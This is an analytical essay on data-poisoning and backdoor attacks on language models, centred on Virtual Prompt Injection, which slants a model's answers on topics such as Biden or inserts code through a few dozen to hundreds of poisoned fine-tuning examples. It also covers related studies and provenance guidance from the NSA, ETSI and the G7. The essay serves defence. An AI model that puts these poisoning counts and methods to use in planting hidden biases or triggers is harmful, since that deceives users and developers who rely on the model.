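
The conclusion also depends on how hard it is to repair a model afterwards, because developers would have less reason to secure the data first if repair were easy. Yan and colleagues' evidence on this is that a debiasing prompt worked poorly, but later results with CleanGen were much better. The argument therefore supports securing the data as a first defense, but it doesn't show that defenses applied after training are useless.

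### Access to the data and visibility of the bias

To support the first premise, Yan and colleagues point out that good training data is expensive, so developers often get it from outside sources, such as the public collection that the company Hugging Face hosts. They also cite OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice and lists data poisoning among the top threats to language models. They don't estimate how many developers use outside data or how often attackers have tried to poison it.

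In their ethics statement, however, they write that an attacker faces a significant obstacle because instruction-tuning data is "not easily accessible." Both statements can be true, but of different developers. A company whose own staff write and check every example is hard to infiltrate, while anyone can upload a poisoned dataset and hope that somebody trains on it. All the experiments start with poisoned examples already in the training set, so they measure the damage after a successful intrusion, not the chance of one.

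The evidence that readers miss the bias is weak. Yan and coauthors relied on their own impression of the steered answers and did not test other readers. The premise also doesn't fit the code attack as tested, since any programmer would notice a line that prints "pwned!", though a subtle security flaw might well escape notice.

The fourth premise follows from how the attack works, since the attacker never has to change the user's input. Yan and colleagues also consider VPI especially harmful because it affects well-meaning users, who far outnumber those who try to misuse a model.

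### How many poisoned examples the attack needs

The second premise has the best support. Poisoning 26 examples in Alpaca's training set (0.05%) raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and poisoning 52 (0.1%) raised it to 40%. Larger numbers added little, with 260 and 520 examples both producing 44.5%. At the price of Alpaca's own data, 52 examples would cost about 50 cents.

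Finding so few examples by hand is also hard. A developer who read 1,000 randomly chosen examples from the set would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 52, and would still have to recognize any that turned up.

Inserting code takes more examples, about 260 (0.5%). Yan and colleagues suspect that the model is slow to learn the pattern because the virtual prompt doesn't specify where in the program to insert the code.

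The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs thus depends on the behavior. Yan and colleagues expect a more complicated virtual prompt or a topic with vaguer boundaries to be harder to learn from a few examples, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not study this systematically. They tested three topics and one line of code, a small sample of what an attacker might want.

### Larger models

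Yan and colleagues also tested whether larger models resist the attack. They had enough compute to retrain all the weights only for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. For larger ones they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the negative response rate at a poisoning rate of 1%, with the clean model's rate in brackets.

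| Model size, trained with LoRA | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% (1.5%) | 61.0% (3.0%) | 16.0% (12.5%) |
| 13 billion | 35.5% (1.5%) | 56.5% (4.5%) | 16.5% (14.0%) |
| 30 billion | 39.0% (1.0%) | 65.5% (5.0%) | 21.0% (11.5%) |
| 65 billion | 40.5% (0.5%) | 72.5% (5.5%) | 28.0% (15.5%) |

The attack's effect relative to the clean model grew by about nine points on each topic from the smallest model to the largest. These figures support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that building larger models will not solve the problem.

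It is less certain whether larger models are more vulnerable. The 7-billion-parameter model was much less affected when trained with LoRA than when all its weights were retrained, which gave rates of 44.5%, 72.0% and 32.0%. The 65-billion-parameter model roughly matched those rates. Perhaps the small model learned less of everything in the training set with LoRA, including the poisoned examples.

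In the fully retrained models, by contrast, negative steering was about as strong at 13 billion parameters as at 7 billion, and the code attack was weaker. Yan and colleagues suggest that the inserted line acts as noise because it has nothing to do with the request, and that larger models are better at ignoring noise. But size may not be the only cause, because the larger model also went through the data five times instead of three, at half the learning rate. Yan and colleagues did not test the code attack on the 30- and 65-billion-parameter models.

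### Whether the number or the share matters

In the tests of the poisoning rate, the training set was always the same size, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together. A developer needs to know which of the two matters, because adding clean data gives protection only if it is the share.

Alexandra Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

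Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 of the documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the share differed by a factor of more than 20 with little effect on the outcome.

Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to VPI. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

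These backdoors are simpler than VPI. A fixed phrase triggers them, whereas a VPI model has to recognize a topic in any wording. They also make the model produce gibberish or comply with a harmful request, which is a cruder change than slanting its answers. Souly and colleagues say that they tested a narrow range of backdoors and that more complex behavior may need more data. They also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

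For a developer, the most important difference is that the clean data they added consisted of harmless instructions without the trigger. In the VPI tests on Biden and Python, clean data on the attacked topic did help. Both findings make sense if the clean examples that counteract poisoning are mainly those that contain the trigger. If so, a dataset ten times the size of Alpaca's would be no safer from 260 poisoned examples about Biden unless the additional data also discussed him.

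*SilentCall* (2026) confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors in models that operate software tools, but the threshold it found was much higher. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. A backdoor counted as installed only if it worked at least 90% of the time, a standard that negative steering on Biden, at 44.5%, would not meet. Even so, the few dozen examples that were enough to slant answers about Biden would not be enough for every backdoor.

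Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the first set doesn't show whether the odd behavior is tied to the task or to the name, and the clean examples show that it is tied to the name.

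Clean examples about Biden should weaken the slant, because they contain the trigger and show the model unslanted responses to it. Clean examples about other politicians might only help the model learn to reserve the slant for Biden. No one has tested this on VPI.

### Two meanings of integrity

Yan and colleagues urge developers to ensure the integrity of their data but do not define "integrity". It can mean that the examples contain nothing harmful, which a developer checks by inspecting their content. It can also mean that the developer knows where the examples came from and that nobody has altered them since. Yan and colleagues tested only inspection, using the quality filter.

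Their third premise makes inspecting the data look less promising. If readers can't see the bias in a steered model's answers, they will probably also miss it in the training examples, which a language model wrote by following the same virtual prompt. The quality filter's uneven results fit this, since it mainly caught poisoned examples with worse answers. Better-hidden bias therefore strengthens the case for securing the data but weakens the case for doing so by reading the examples.

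An appendix to the VPI paper gives another reason to look beyond the text of training examples. Yan and colleagues used the same technique for a useful purpose, with "Let's think step by step" as the virtual prompt and school mathematics as the trigger scenario. Alpaca's accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%. Like poisoned examples, the training examples used here have responses that follow an instruction missing from the text, but a developer might add them on purpose. Whether they count as tampering depends on who added them and whether the developer agreed.

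Inspection can also fail because the effect of an example depends on the rest of the training set. A developer who tested a supplier's data by training a model on it alone would have found nothing wrong with the German number lists. Clarke and colleagues therefore warn against auditing or filtering a dataset in isolation. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data survives every data-level defense they tested. They recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

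Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has handled it, also has gaps. People often check a file for alterations with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. This would reveal tampering with a trusted dataset after its release, but not poisoning by an attacker who published the dataset or worked on it as an annotator, because the original hash would have been computed from data that was already poisoned.

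Against these attackers, a record of who wrote each example lets a developer decide beforehand whom to trust and limits the damage once someone discovers a problem. The quality filter missed 106 of the 520 poisoned examples that praised Biden. If one annotator had written all 520 and the developer had kept such a record, recognizing one as poisoned would be enough to find and remove the rest. Keeping this record is realistic for instruction tuning, where a dataset may have only tens of thousands of examples. However, an attacker could still spread the work over several accounts, and someone has to notice the first bad example.

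### What official guidance asks of developers

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 gives provenance a large role. The most detailed advice is in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It adopts a definition of data integrity based on where data comes from and on whether it has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly." On provenance, the agencies ask organizations to:

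- use data from authoritative sources where possible, and log its origin and every later change in a signed record that nobody can rewrite;
- check hashes when storing or transferring data;
- have the original data signed digitally, and each revision signed by the person who made it, including data for fine-tuning;
- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data.

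The signatures come closest to protecting a developer against a malicious annotator, because they tie each change to a person. The certificate protects less, since it covers only compromises the supplier knows about. A supplier who had unknowingly accepted 52 slanted examples about Biden could sign it in good faith.

The agencies recommend that developers establish the provenance of their data, check datasets for malicious material before use, and remove suspicious examples. But for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, they call data filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods.

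Later experiments fit poorly with one suggestion from the NSA and its partners, which is to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when these are few. Adding clean data worked in the VPI tests when it was about the attacked topic. But Souly and colleagues found almost no benefit from a hundredfold increase in general clean data, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data without the trigger made matters worse.

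The European standards body ETSI turned some of this into formal requirements in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, adopted in December 2025. Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Developers should also document the sources of their fine-tuning data.

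ETSI's reason is that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and good records let them check whether a reported attack affected their data. These records would work well if researchers exposed a poisoned public dataset. They would help less against a malicious annotator, because a web address and a date identify the dataset but not who wrote a particular example.

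Other guidance concerns what suppliers tell their customers. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended minimum contents for a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components and their suppliers. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the inventory covers datasets as well as models and software. A company that buys a fine-tuned model could then learn which datasets went into it and check them against later reports of poisoning.
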